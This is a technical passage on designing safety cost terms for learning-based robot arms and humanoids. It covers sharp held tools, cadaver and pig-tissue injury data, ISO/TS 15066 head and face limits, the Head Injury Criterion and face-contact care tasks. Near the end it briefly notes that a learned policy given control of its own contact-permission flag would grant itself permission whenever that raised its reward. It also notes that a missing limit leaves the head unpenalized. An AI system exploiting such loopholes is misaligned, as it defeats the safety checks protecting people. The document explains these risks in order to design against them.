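The pad stays below both pressure limits for the palm (260 N/cm² from Mainz and 70 N/cm² from the Fraunhofer control group), and the tip is far above both. The sheet edge exceeds both but stays below 520 N/cm², the doubled Mainz value for short contact, so a pressure cost that followed the specification exactly would not penalize it.

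A sharp object may produce a lower peak force than a blunt one. In the spring model, F = v√(μk), the stiffness k describes tissue under a blunt surface, and a point sinks in more easily. If, for illustration, the stiffness under a tip were a quarter of k, the peak force would halve to about 25 N and the tip would go twice as deep. Training on peak force alone could therefore favour the sharper of two tools.

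### Why average pressure misses cuts and punctures

Skin tears where the local stress is highest, and an average over the contact area does not show that maximum. The average becomes more misleading once the object enters the skin. Suppose the arm presses the corner of a cube straight into the back of a hand with a steady 49 N. The cross-section of the corner at depth h is about 2.6h². At a depth of 1 mm this is 2.6 mm², and the average pressure is about 1,900 N/cm². At 3 mm it is 23 mm², and the average pressure is about 210 N/cm², a ninth of the earlier value, even though the corner has gone through the skin, which is only about 2.3 mm thick there. A program that used the average pressure at maximum depth would therefore rate the wound as milder than the earlier dent.

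Pressure also includes only the force perpendicular to the skin. A knife cuts a tomato more easily when someone draws it across than when they push it straight down, but a pressure cost does not distinguish between the two movements.

Pressure sensors add a further error because each cell reports the average pressure over its own area. If the cells measure 1 cm by 1 cm and the contact falls within one cell, the sensor reads 49 N/cm² for all three contacts in the table above. With 5 mm cells, it reads 196 N/cm² for the tip, a twenty-fifth of the true value.

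Many simulators have a similar problem because they treat objects as rigid and return a force at a contact point with no area, so the designer has to supply one. They also tend to replace detailed shapes with simple ones to save computing time. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety system called SARA shield that represents each part of the robot as a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. A capsule has no edges, so the system stores the tool's sharpness separately, as a label that selects the contact limit. A contact cost can use the same kind of label.

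### What the standards cover

Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* that the official limits assume contact areas of at least 1 cm², and the standards advise users to avoid contact with edges and corners. Thumm and colleagues add that no ISO standard sets force limits for sharp contact. In the final draft of the revised ISO 10218-2, a reduced-speed mode treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe, but the mode permits only blunt robot surfaces. The arm in the running example moves at that speed, so whether the mode covers it depends on the screwdriver in its gripper.

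The advice gives designers no number to put in the cost for a tool the robot must hold. Robin Kirschner, who also led the 2022 comparison of readings of ISO/TS 15066, ran two series of experiments to supply one.

### Drop tests on clamped tissue

In the first series, the team dropped a weighted metal shape onto animal tissue that rested on a support and could not recoil. They used the small rear toes of pigs, called dew claws, as substitutes for human fingers, and chicken drumsticks as a second reference. They tested 351 impacts on 117 dew claws and 117 impacts on 39 drumsticks, with falling masses of about 0.5 to 8 kg and speeds of 0.2 to 2.0 m/s.

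The three aluminium shapes were a wedge with a 90° angle, the corner of a tetrahedron, and a sheet 1.5 mm thick, all with unrounded edges. Kirschner and colleagues call the tetrahedron the "edge" impactor, but it touches with a point, so it is listed below as a point. After each impact, the team examined the skin and then opened the specimen to look for damage to muscle and bone. The table gives the average peak force and its spread for each type of injury. A dash means the study gives no force.

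| Shape and specimen | Imprint (N) | Skin cut (N) | Muscle injury (N) | Bone injury (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge, pig | 498 ± 389 | 1,279 ± 772 | – | – |
| Point, pig | 197 ± 192 | 496 ± 391 | – | 796 ± 531 |
| Sheet, pig | 350 ± 351 | 860 ± 448 | – | 1,469 ± 346 |
| Wedge, chicken | 77 ± 20 | 93 ± 27 | 82 ± 51 | 137 ± 39 |
| Point, chicken | 32 ± 8 | 78 ± 18 | 51 ± 28 | 95 ± 22 |
| Sheet, chicken | 19 ± 3 | 94 ± 0 | 98 ± 64 | 168 ± 54 |

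The point cut pig skin at less than half the average force of the wedge, so geometry matters. However, force is a poor guide to the type of injury, and no single force limit could separate harmless contacts from harmful ones in these data. The peak force on a clamped hand in the running example, 137 N, is within the ranges for both imprints (5 to 389 N) and cuts (105 to 887 N) from a point on pig tissue. In the chicken specimens, the point injured muscle at a lower average force than it took to cut skin.

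The wedge cut pig skin at almost fourteen times the force that cut chicken skin. Chicken skin is 0.6 to 1.5 mm thick and pig skin 1 to 6 mm, so human skin on the back of the hand lies between them. Slaughterhouses heat pig skin, which makes it tougher, so a limit based on it may be too high for people. Pig looks like the better substitute for bone. Chicken bones are hollow and break too easily, while the sheet injured pig bone at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 N, similar to the 1,011 to 2,129 N at which most fractures occurred in an earlier study of human cadaver fingers clamped in car windows. That study also had outliers down to 291 N, and it provides no similar comparison for skin.

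Kirschner and colleagues tested each combination of mass, speed, shape and location only three times, so they did no statistical analysis. Three impacts without a cut are weak evidence of safety, because even if the true rate of cuts were 60%, three impacts would all leave no cut about 6% of the time.

The team then tested the data on a real robot. They chose a posture with a low effective mass and had the robot drive either a Phillips screwdriver or an electronics breadboard into dew claws held against a wooden wall.

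| Held object | Effective mass | Speed | Hits on bone | Hits with an imprint | Hits with an open, muscle or bone injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screwdriver | 1.50 kg | 0.1 m/s | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Breadboard | 1.92 kg | 0.2 m/s | 13 | 13 | 0 |

These trials show that a robot can carry such objects slowly without breaking pig skin. The true injury rate could still be fairly high, because 16 hits without injury are compatible with a rate of up to about 17% at the 95% confidence level. The hits also came from only three claws per object, so they are less informative than 16 independent tests.

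Kirschner and colleagues conclude from the drop tests that sharp impacts without open wounds seem feasible below 0.5 m/s, depending on the mass. In their second study, they describe the same data less favourably, reporting that impacts at 0.25 m/s and above easily caused cuts and that the masses that left only imprints were mostly below 4 kg. The running example is right at that boundary.

### Pendulum tests on tissue that can recoil

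For the second series, described in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) built two pendulums. One carried the pig specimen and could swing back after impact. The other represented the robot, with effective masses of about 3 to 9 kg and the same three shapes at its tip. The team ran 720 impacts at target speeds of 0.25 to 2.0 m/s, on dew claws and on the middle part of pig feet, which served as a substitute for the back of the hand.

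Six tests were invalid because the skin already had defects. Of the other 714, 94 left no visible injury, 268 left an imprint, 333 cut only the skin, and 19 also damaged tendon or bone. The table gives the percentage of impacts that cut the skin. The lighter specimen pendulum had an effective mass of 2.6 kg, roughly that of a hand and forearm, and the heavier one had 6.4 kg, closer to that of a whole arm.

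| Shape | Human mass | Below 0.5 m/s | Below 1 m/s | Up to 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 2.6 kg | 0% | 0% | 19.8% |
| Wedge | 6.4 kg | 0% | 8.3% | 31.8% |
| Point | 2.6 kg | 0% | 25.0% | 54.2% |
| Point | 6.4 kg | 16.7% | 31.7% | 62.7% |
| Sheet | 2.6 kg | 0% | 6.3% | 40.6% |
| Sheet | 6.4 kg | 0% | 6.3% | 39.6% |

Each column after the first also includes the slower tests, so the risk at exactly 1 or 2 m/s is higher than the percentage shown. Injuries to tendon or bone occurred only in the fastest group, in 0.5 to 4.7% of impacts.

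The study's summary reports low injury probabilities below 0.5 m/s. This fits the data for the wedge and the sheet, but the point still cut the heavier specimen in one of six impacts. Kirschner and colleagues attach little significance to the difference in results between the two human masses because pig skin varies so much. The spring model suggests that some of the difference is real. For a 4 kg robot, the reduced mass rises from 1.6 to 2.5 kg when the human mass rises from 2.6 to 6.4 kg, so the tissue must absorb over 50% more energy at the same speed. A cost term should therefore not rely on an arm always giving way easily.

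Speeds in the slowest tests were also uncertain. The pendulum averaged 0.34 m/s against a target of 0.25 m/s, with a spread of 0.10 m/s. The higher average makes the clean results below 0.5 m/s somewhat more reassuring for the running example, but few impacts were at that example's exact speed.

Force again separated the injuries poorly. With the heavier specimen, the point left no visible injury at 57 ± 27 N, an imprint at 105 ± 97 N and a cut at 448 ± 246 N. Many of the cuts occurred near or above 500 N, the upper limit of the sensor's official range. The sensor also took only 300 readings per second, compared with 10,000 in the drop tests, which is one reason Kirschner and colleagues advise against comparing forces between the two studies.

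In the study, the masses and speeds that caused injury were more than twice as high when the specimen could recoil. Thumm and colleagues cite the same study as finding critical skin injuries at 5 to 20 times the speed of the clamped case. The smaller factor is the safer basis for a cost term. In the spring model, recoil reduces the force of a 4 kg robot by a factor of only 1.6 if the hand and forearm together have an effective mass of 2.6 kg.

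Both series used dead tissue, which cannot show bruises. Both also tested only straight-on impacts, leaving sideways, shearing contact for later work. They are therefore much stronger evidence about a robot that bumps into someone with a corner than about one that draws a blade across a hand.

### From an injury map to a permitted speed

If force does not distinguish the injuries, the cost needs other inputs. The idea of using mass, speed and geometry goes back to Haddadin and colleagues' *On making robots understand safety* (2012), which turned injury experiments into maps for robot control. For each contact shape, a map shows which injury each combination of effective mass and speed caused. The robot computes its effective mass at a possible point of impact and uses the map for that contact shape to find the highest permitted speed. Both series by Kirschner and colleagues produced such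 maps for the hand.

All three inputs are available before the robot touches anyone, unlike a peak force. The robot can also change them by slowing down, moving into a posture with a lower effective mass or turning a different side of the tool towards the person. The 2012 method had to assume that the person stands still and that the robot knows the direction of the contact. Thumm and colleagues call the second assumption unrealistic, and their system checks every place the robot and the person could reach in the next moments.

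They also reduce the maps to a single energy limit T for each shape, body part and type of contact. The permitted speed of a robot with effective mass m is then

v_lim = √(2T / m).

The table applies this to the 4 kg arm and a hand.

| Surface that leads | T, hand clamped | Permitted speed | T, hand free | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.49 m/s | 0.49 J | 0.49 m/s |
| Wedge | 0.05 J | 0.16 m/s | 2.0 J | 1.00 m/s |
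| Point | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s | 0.375 J | 0.43 m/s |
| Sheet | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s | 0.9 J | 0.67 m/s |

A designer should not copy these values unchanged. In the last two columns, a free hand tolerates a wedge or a sheet at a higher speed than a blunt surface, which makes no physical sense. This happens because the blunt limit is the ISO value, based on pain, while the sharp limits for a free hand come from the pendulum tests and are based on broken skin. A simple remedy is to use the lower of the blunt and sharp limits, which reduces the limits for the wedge and the sheet to 0.49 m/s.

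The blunt-contact energy limit of 0.49 J is also too high for a clamped hand. It corresponds to a force of about 270 N, close to the doubled limit for transient contact. With the quasi-static limit of 140 N, the permitted speed is 0.26 m/s, as in the previous section.

The limit for a point on a clamped hand allows the 4 kg arm to move at 0.10 m/s, but the slowest drop test was at 0.2 m/s. Using the energy formula at the lower speed assumes that a heavy, slow impact does the same damage as a light, fast one with equal energy. The screwdriver trials come closest to testing this assumption. They ran at 0.1 m/s, but with a mass of only 1.5 kg, so the energy was 0.0075 J, just over a third of the limit.

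Thumm and colleagues tested their system with five clamped collisions for each combination of four tool shapes and five body regions. No measured force exceeded the limit they had derived from the energies, which shows that the controller stays within its limits. The measuring device had no skin, so the tests cannot show whether the limits prevent wounds.

### A cost that depends on the held object

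The cost needs a description of everything the gripper may hold. For each object, the designer lists the features that could touch someone first, such as the tip of a screwdriver, its shaft and its handle, and gives each one a position, a direction and a shape class (blunt, wedge, point or sheet). The gripper needs the same list, because its fingers may have corners. The policy must also observe which object the gripper holds and how it is held in order to learn to carry a screwdriver more carefully than a sponge.

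At each time step, the program finds the feature that would reach the person first and computes that feature's own speed v towards the nearest body part. If the wrist turns at 1 radian per second, the tip of a screwdriver that extends 20 cm from it moves at 0.2 m/s even when the wrist stays in place. The effective mass m includes the tool, so a 1 kg drill on the 4 kg arm may raise m to about 5 kg and lower the limit for a point on a clamped hand from 0.10 to 0.09 m/s. For a blade, using the total speed, whatever its direction, is safer because a blade that moves along the skin can have almost no speed towards it.

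The cost term is

c_sharp = Σ nₜ · max(0, (vₜ / v_lim)² − 1) Δt.

The flag b from the previous section determines whether v_lim takes the clamped or free value from the lookup. Before contact, the program should set b to 1 if a table, wall or other obstacle could block the hand's recoil. The factor nₜ is 1 if the feature could reach the person before the robot has time to stop, and 0 otherwise. Thumm and colleagues assume that people move no faster than 1.6 m/s. If the arm approaches at 0.25 m/s and needs 0.2 s to stop, the feature could reach a person within (0.25 + 1.6) × 0.2 = 0.37 m.

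Suppose the arm moves a screwdriver, tip first, towards a hand resting on a table. The tip is a point and the hand cannot recoil, so T is 0.02 J and v_lim is 0.10 m/s. At 0.25 m/s, the speed is 2.5 times its limit and the energy is 6.25 times its limit, so the cost grows by 5.25 per second. The arm covers the last 0.37 m in about 1.5 s, for a total cost of 7.8. If the arm slows to 0.10 m/s, the cost is zero. The cost is also zero at 0.25 m/s if the smooth handle leads, because the clamped limit for a blunt surface is 0.26 m/s. If the force follows the blunt formula, the peak-force cost is zero in all three cases.

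The square in the formula makes the cost rise much more steeply with speed. Without it, the same approach would have a cost of 2.2 at 0.25 m/s and only 3.3 at 1 m/s, because a faster arm spends less time near the hand. With the square, the cost for the same distance rises from 7.8 at the lower speed to about 37 at the higher one.

Applying the cost before contact also helps training. If the cost starts only when a tip touches skin, the policy has to produce many simulated stabbings before it can learn which movements lead to them. A cost on the approach gives the policy information in every episode in which someone is nearby, while it can still slow down or turn the tool away.

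A speed limit has a gap when the robot stands still. A person can walk into a screwdriver that a stationary arm is holding out, and the term above is then zero. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg that moves at 1.6 m/s has 0.77 J of kinetic energy, about twice the limit for a point on a free hand. Thumm and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that people do not move into harmful contact. A designer can cover it with a small charge per second while a sharp feature is within range and points towards a person:

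c_point = Σ a_p · nₜ · pₜ Δt,

where pₜ is 1 if the direction of the feature is within, say, 45° of the nearest body part. Like the fixed penalty for trapping, the weight a_p is a design choice without injury data behind it. It should be large enough to make the robot carry tools with the tip down or towards itself, and small enough that the robot can still use them.

### Objects the robot does not recognize

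In simulation, the object in the gripper is known, but a robot in a home or workshop will often pick up things that are not on its list. A cautious rule treats every unknown object as a point. This limits the 4 kg arm to 0.10 m/s where it could pin a hand and 0.43 m/s elsewhere.

This rule may slow the robot less than one might expect. Thumm and colleagues recorded six people during five assembly and stacking tasks and simulated a robot working in the same space. They measured how much of its path the robot completed relative to a robot with no safety system. With SARA shield, it completed 92.6% with a blunt tool and 92.5% with a mixture of sharp ones. The shape made almost no difference because most possible contacts were free, and the limits for free contact are high. When the robot did not distinguish free from clamped contact, it had to use the clamped limits everywhere, and the figure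 fell to about 82%. The result depends on good tracking of the person, for which the laboratory used a motion-capture system, and on free-contact limits without the correction described above.

A camera can narrow down the shape, but if it mistakes a chisel for a sponge, the robot may move at several times the permitted speed. The opposite error only delays the robot by a few seconds. The program should therefore use the strictest shape class that the camera has not ruled out with high confidence. Objects can also change class while the robot holds them, as when a cup breaks or a box opens and exposes a thin edge. Training should include some episodes in which the label is wrong or changes halfway through, so that the policy doesn't rely on it completely.

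### Banning exposed tools or slowing down

Some safety engineers would not let a robot carry an exposed sharp tool near people. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016), Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots says that a force-limited robot handling a knife is not an acceptable collaborative application and needs proper guarding. A ban is easy to check, because an inspector only has to see whether the blade is covered. It also doesn't depend on pig-skin data, correct labels or a camera that tracks every hand.

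Kirschner and colleagues reply that factories cannot avoid edges completely. Circuit boards have thin edges and screwdrivers have tips, and a robot that must not bring them near people cannot help with much assembly work. Experiments by Thumm and colleagues give an idea of how much safety restrictions reduce a robot's progress. On a real robot with a pointed tool, their system completed about 94% of the path that an unrestricted robot would have covered. A system that stopped the robot before any contact was possible completed about 56%.

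Speed scaling is reasonable for circuit boards, sheet material and screwdrivers, because the tested shapes resemble them and slow impacts rarely broke the skin. The evidence for it is weaker when a point could pin a hand against a surface, because the permitted speed is then outside the range of the drop tests. The designer can keep the robot away from places where this could happen while a person is within reach, or use a limit well below 0.10 m/s.

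For knives, needles and saw blades, a ban is the better choice for now. Neither series tested a sharpened blade, a rotating one or a slicing movement, so the maps contain no known safe speed for these tools. The robot can still carry such a tool in a sheath or behind a guard. In training, the designer can represent the ban as a separate cost, with a budget of zero, that equals 1 in every time step when an unguarded blade is within a person's reach. Since a policy can violate even a budget of zero, the deployed robot also needs an interlock, a mechanism outside the learned policy that stops the arm or covers the blade when someone comes close.

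## Handling strikes to the head and face

The official tables give most body regions one limit for quasi-static contact and a higher one for transient contact, but they give the skull, forehead and face only quasi-static limits. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) lists the values that ISO/TS 15066 adopted. The limits for sustained force are 130 N on the skull and forehead and 65 N on the face. The pressure limits are 130 N/cm² at the middle of the forehead and 110 N/cm² at the temple and the jaw muscle. Where other regions have a multiplier of 2 for short contact, the table lists "none" for the head and face. Annex M of the 2025 standard kept the same limits.

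"None" could mean that no impact is acceptable or that no multiplier applies. Behrens and Elkmann (2019) take the first view in *From Head to Toe*, stating that the specification does not currently allow impacts to the head and neck. Zanella and colleagues take the second view and apply the quasi-static limits to impacts without scaling. For a Franka Emika Panda arm, they calculate average permitted speeds of 0.283 m/s for the skull and 0.217 m/s for the face.

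DGUV's instructions fit the first view better. The workplace layout must rule out contact with the head, even during foreseeable misuse such as leaning over the work to watch it. If the layout cannot fully rule it out, the designer must keep such contact to a minimum and measure its force and pressure. Contact with the eyes or larynx is never allowed. DGUV suggests keeping large movements low, limiting the robot's range, turning edges away from the operator and adding guards, which can be transparent.

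No other official table fills this gap for the head and face. ISO's draft report on contact with machines in general, *Safety of machinery* (2025), covers the body only up to the shoulders.

### The running example at head height

Suppose the 4 kg arm meets a forehead at 0.25 m/s. The table that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reprint gives the head an effective mass of 4.4 kg and the skull a stiffness of 150 N/mm. The reduced mass is 4 × 4.4 / 8.4 = 2.1 kg, and

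F = v √(μk) = 0.25 × √(2.1 × 150,000) ≈ 140 N.

The face is half as stiff as the skull, so the same blow produces 99 N. If the head rests against a wall and cannot recoil, the forces rise to 194 N on the skull and 137 N on the face.

The 130 N limit is for sustained force, so comparing the 140 N with it does not show that the arm needs to slow down by only 7%. DGUV took the limit from a review of 180 sources, and it refers to injuries below grade 1 of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, the mildest grade. The model also treats the head as a single mass that moves in a straight line behind one spring. It leaves out the nose, teeth and eyes, and the head's rotation.

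The Fraunhofer volunteers received blows at three points on the head. The table compares Behrens and Elkmann's preliminary pain thresholds for these points with the official quasi-static limits.

| Test point | Official force limit | Measured, slow | Measured, impact | Official pressure limit | Measured, impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 N | 110 N | 140 N | 130 N/cm² | 190 N/cm² |
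| Temple | 130 N | 80 N | 90 N | 110 N/cm² | 80 N/cm² |
| Jaw muscle | 65 N | 50 N | 70 N | 110 N/cm² | 60 N/cm² |

Without scaling, the official force limits work fairly well for pain at the forehead and jaw, where they are slightly below the measured impact thresholds. At the temple, the force limit is 40 N too high. The official pressure limits are too high at both the temple and the jaw, although the two laboratories' pressure readings are hard to compare. The measurements did not cover the nose, mouth or eye. Although they can show that a blow would probably hurt, they do not establish that a painless blow is harmless.

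### How programs mishandle the missing value

A programmer who copies the limits into a contact cost has to put something in the empty field. The table shows the results of four common choices in the running example.

| Treatment of the missing value | Skull limit | Growing peak cost at 0.25 m/s | Permitted speed, skull | Permitted speed, face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the region | None | 0 | Any | Any |
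| Borrow the neck's transient limit | 300 N | 0 | 0.54 m/s | 0.76 m/s |
| Double the quasi-static limit, as elsewhere | 260 N | 0 | 0.46 m/s | 0.33 m/s |
| Use the quasi-static limit | 130 N | 0.08 | 0.23 m/s | 0.16 m/s |

An empty field can cause the region to be skipped by accident. Many programs read the field as "not a number", and any test of whether a force is greater than that value is false. The fixed peak cost is then zero at every speed, so the policy learns that the head is the only part of the body it can hit without a penalty. Storing the multiplier as 0 instead makes the limit 0 N, and the growing cost then divides by zero.

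Shortened versions of the table can also hide the gap. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi list the head limits of 130 N and 65 N under "maximum permissible force", in the same column as the limits for the hand and back. A reader who doubles that column for short contacts will double the head values too. *A Virtual Pressure and Force Sensor for Safety Evaluation in Collaboration Robot* simulates a UR5 arm striking the forehead and takes its thresholds from ISO/TS 15066, but the specification has no transient value for a free blow to the forehead.

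The data file should therefore store the word "excluded" for transient contact with these regions, and the program should stop with an error if any formula uses that entry as a number.

### Fractures and eye injuries

A blow to the head can break bone, damage an eye or injure the brain, and each injury depends on a different quantity. Peak force over a known area is a reasonable guide to fractures. In classic experiments from the early 1970s, Schneider and Nahum struck the facial bones of human cadavers with a padded impactor of about 6.5 cm². They proposed minimum tolerance levels of roughly 660 N for the upper jaw, 890 N for the cheekbone and 4,000 N for the forehead. The lower jaw tolerated about 1,780 N from the front but half as much from the side.

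In the spring model, the 4 kg arm would reach 660 N on a free face at about 1.7 m/s, or at 1.2 m/s if the head is against a wall. A speed of 0.25 m/s is far below both, so a broad, smooth surface is unlikely to cause a fracture. The cadaver values do not apply to a narrow tool, which concentrates the load.

The eye needs separate treatment because the bony rim of the socket protects it only from objects wider than the opening. A robot's padded forearm will mostly load the brow and cheekbone, but a gripper finger or cable end can reach the eyeball. Light sliding contact can scratch the cornea at a force too low for many arms to detect as a collision. No value in the force tables covers this, and a contact cost that applies the face's 65 N limit to the eye would be seriously wrong.

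### Brain injury and the Head Injury Criterion

The brain can suffer when the head speeds up or slows down suddenly, even if the skull stays intact. Car-safety engineers estimate this risk with the Head Injury Criterion (HIC):

HIC = max over t₁, t₂ of (t₂ − t₁) · [ (1 / (t₂ − t₁)) ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5

Here a(t) is the acceleration of the head's centre of mass in multiples of gravity, and t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of the time window in seconds. The result is the highest value for any window up to a maximum length, usually 15 or 36 milliseconds. The exponent of 2.5 makes a short, violent acceleration count for more than a long, gentle one with the same change in speed. US car rules set a limit of 700 for an average adult male dummy, using the 15-millisecond maximum.

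In the running example, the head's acceleration peaks at about 3.3 times gravity and the contact lasts 12 milliseconds, which gives a HIC of 0.09. At 2 m/s, the HIC would be about 17. By this measure, such an arm is far from dangerous.

Haddadin and colleagues at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, reached a similar result in crash tests in the late 2000s. They hit a crash-test dummy's head with several robots, ranging from DLR's 14 kg lightweight arm to a KUKA industrial robot weighing more than two tonnes. At about 2 m/s, the HIC for a head that was free to move stayed far below the level associated with severe injury, even with the heaviest robot. The spring model explains this because, as with the hand, the reduced mass can't exceed the mass of the struck part, here 4.4 kg.

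A low HIC does not rule out a facial fracture. If a robot of unlimited mass hits a face that is free to move at 2 m/s, the model gives a HIC of only about 36 but a force of 1,150 N, which is above the tolerance levels for the upper jaw and cheekbone. Haddadin and colleagues also warned that facial fractures are possible at speeds where the HIC is low.

The HIC is misleading when the head is against a wall. A head that cannot move does not accelerate, so its HIC is close to zero, but the force on the skull is higher than if the head were free and keeps rising with the mass of the robot. The DLR team concluded that a heavy industrial robot could kill someone this way.

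The HIC also leaves out rotation, which strains brain tissue by shearing it. If the arm's blow lands 8 cm to one side of the head's centre, the head spins at about 2.5 radians per second, but the HIC falls from 0.09 to 0.04 because some of the impulse turns the head. These figures assume a moment of inertia of 0.02 kg·m² for the head and ignore the neck's resistance. To account for rotation, newer car-safety measures use the head's angular velocity. Zanella and colleagues mention another alternative, Head Impact Power, which estimates the risk of concussion from the rate of energy transfer. All these measures were designed for single severe impacts, so they help little with repeated minor ones.

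A simulator with a jointed neck can record HIC and angular velocity, which are useful for ranking bad outcomes after a test but should not serve as limits that the robot is allowed to approach.

### Humanoids and falls

Most of the evidence so far concerns arms fixed to a bench, which people can keep their heads away from. A humanoid walks around with its hands at the height of a child's or a seated adult's head. According to Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, Figure AI placed its third-generation humanoid in homes for testing in late 2025, with foam-padded limbs and sensors that detect forces as small as three grams. The product-liability lawyer who wrote the article argues that no coherent US regulatory framework covers such machines, and gives failure to tell a child from an adult as an example of their limitations. A contact cost that assumes heads are always above a certain height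 would fail in a home with children or seated adults.

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure fired him days after he raised concerns with executives. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel says he warned that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his allegations falsehoods that it will discredit in court. Because these are claims in a legal dispute, a designer should not derive a force value from them.

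A humanoid can also injure someone by falling, even if its arms don't move. A rough model is a uniform rod, 1.5 m tall with a mass of 60 kg, that tips over from its feet. When the top has dropped to 1.2 m, about the height of a seated person's head, the top is moving at 3 m/s with an effective mass of 20 kg. The spring model gives a force of about 1,500 N on a face that is free to move, well above the fracture level for a cheekbone. Cutting the power, the usual response to a collision, may cause such a fall.

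*Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes padding for life-size humanoids that researchers tested in falls down stairs, drops from several heights and flips. Pressure films on the robot's surface recorded much lower peak pressures with the padding, and the robots kept working after repeated impacts. The tests show that the padding protects the robot, but they give less information about how well it would protect a person underneath.

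In the spring model, a pad with a stiffness of 50 N/mm would halve the force on the skull in the running example, from 140 to 70 N. But if the collision remains elastic, the head's speed still changes by 0.24 m/s, and an off-centre blow still turns the head. Padding is therefore useful, but it does not justify a larger budget for head contact.

### A constraint that excludes head contact

Because no transient limit exists, the cost should not ask how hard the robot may hit a head. It should charge the robot for any movement from which a blow could follow. As with held tools, the charge starts before contact:

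c_head = Σ hₜ (1 + Eₜ / E₀) vₜ Δt, subject to E[c_head] ≤ 0.

Here vₜ is the speed of the nearest robot part towards the head, in metres per second, or zero if that part is still or moving away. The flag hₜ is 1 if the part could reach the head before the arm can stop, and 0 otherwise. With the 0.2 s stopping time and 1.6 m/s human speed from the section on held tools, hₜ is 1 when the part is within (vₜ + 1.6) × 0.2 metres of the head.

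The energy Eₜ is ½ μ vₜ², where μ is the reduced mass of the robot's effective mass and the head's 4.4 kg. If a wall, headrest or pillow supports the head, the program should use the robot's full effective mass in place of μ. The reference energy E₀ is 0.028 J, the energy stored in the model's face at 65 N. It only sets the scale and is not a threshold. The 1 in the brackets gives even a very slow approach a cost, and the energy term makes the cost of a fast approach much higher.

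Suppose the arm advances through the whole zone until it touches a free head.

| Approach speed | Length of zone | c_head |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m/s | 0.33 m | 0.4 |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.37 m | 1.2 |
| 1 m/s | 0.52 m | 20 |

The factor vₜ Δt is the distance that the robot part advances in one time step. Without it, the cost would grow with time, and approaching someone's face at 0.05 m/s would score worse than approaching at 0.25 m/s. The factor also lets the policy stop adding cost at any time by holding still or backing away, so a person who leans towards a stationary arm does not make the constraint impossible to satisfy. The cost for pointed features in the previous section covers a stationary arm that holds out a screwdriver. Training should include people who lean in, bend down and stand up under the arm.

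The head constraint needs its own budget. If the designer sums head and hand costs under one budget, the policy can offset contact with a head by touching fewer hands. With a separate budget of zero, no reward can compensate for a violation. Because c_head is never negative, an average of zero also means that practically every episode has a cost of zero, so many good episodes cannot make up for a few bad ones. A later section covers how training algorithms handle several budgets.

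Training may not reduce the cost to exactly zero. A budget of 0.001 would still allow one full approach at 0.25 m/s in about 1,200 episodes, which is too often for a robot that runs thousands of cycles a day. The deployed robot therefore needs an interlock, as it does with exposed blades. This interlock checks the same distance and stops the arm.

Both the policy and the interlock need to know where the head is. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a system that locates people with cameras and raises the robot's speed when they are far enough away. Without such tracking, integrators typically set one constant speed for the worst collision possible at that workplace. Zanella and colleagues calculate that assuming every contact could involve the face would limit the Panda arm to 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if clamping is also possible.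 That is a tenth or less of the speed they would allow for most other parts of the body, and the calculation still applies the face's quasi-static limit to an impact.

If the camera stops detecting a head, the program should still treat the head as present. It can expand the zone around the last known position by 1.6 m for every second without a detection. For a humanoid that is close to losing its balance, the program should also set hₜ to 1 for anyone within falling distance and set vₜ to the speed the falling part would have at head height.

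### Care tasks that require touching the face

A robot that feeds, shaves or washes someone has to touch the face, so strictly excluding facial contact would make these tasks impossible. The industrial standards do not cover care robots and contain no alternative rule, although ISO notes that the safety principles of ISO/TS 15066 can be useful elsewhere.

One solution is to keep the exclusion as the default and switch it off only for a narrowly defined contact. The program multiplies c_head by (1 − pₜ), where pₜ is 1 only while all of the following hold:

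- The person, or someone entitled to decide for them, has agreed to this task and can end it at any moment by a means that works with a full mouth or a weak voice.
- The part that approaches is the intended one, such as the bowl of a soft spoon or the guarded head of an electric shaver.
- It approaches the intended area, such as the lips or cheek. The eyes are never a permitted area.
- The tracker has a current view of the face, and the speed and force are below limits for that task.

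The policy must not set pₜ itself, because it would learn to permit contact whenever that increased its reward. A separate program should set pₜ and withdraw permission as soon as any condition fails. The full exclusion still applies to every other part of the robot, so the elbow may not touch the forehead while the spoon is at the lips.

The force limit for a permitted touch should come from the task. The jaw muscle's pain threshold of 50 N for slow loads is no guide to feeding, because a spoon that pressed on someone's lips with 40 N would be intolerable. A designer could measure the forces that experienced carers use and set the limit, F_care, close to them. Within the permitted contact, a second term then applies:

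c_care = Σ pₜ · max(0, Fₜ / F_care − 1) Δt.

If the measurements lead to a limit of 5 N, the spring model would allow the rigid 4 kg arm to approach the face at only 9 mm/s when the head is against a headrest. Mounting the spoon on a soft spring of 0.5 N/mm helps far more than slowing down. At 50 mm/s, the force would then be about 2.2 N and the spring would compress by 4.5 mm, which leaves some room for the person to cough or turn. The controller still has to pull the arm back if the head keeps moving, because each further millimetre adds 0.5 N.

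The hold term from the section on clamping should also stay active, since a person lying against a pillow cannot pull away. Its force limit and time allowance need to suit the task, because a shaver has to stay on the cheek longer than a spoon stays at the lips. People who cannot turn their heads or signal distress are the most likely users of such a robot, so a carer with a stop button should be present until trials with these users support a less strict rule.

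## Estimating injury below the skin

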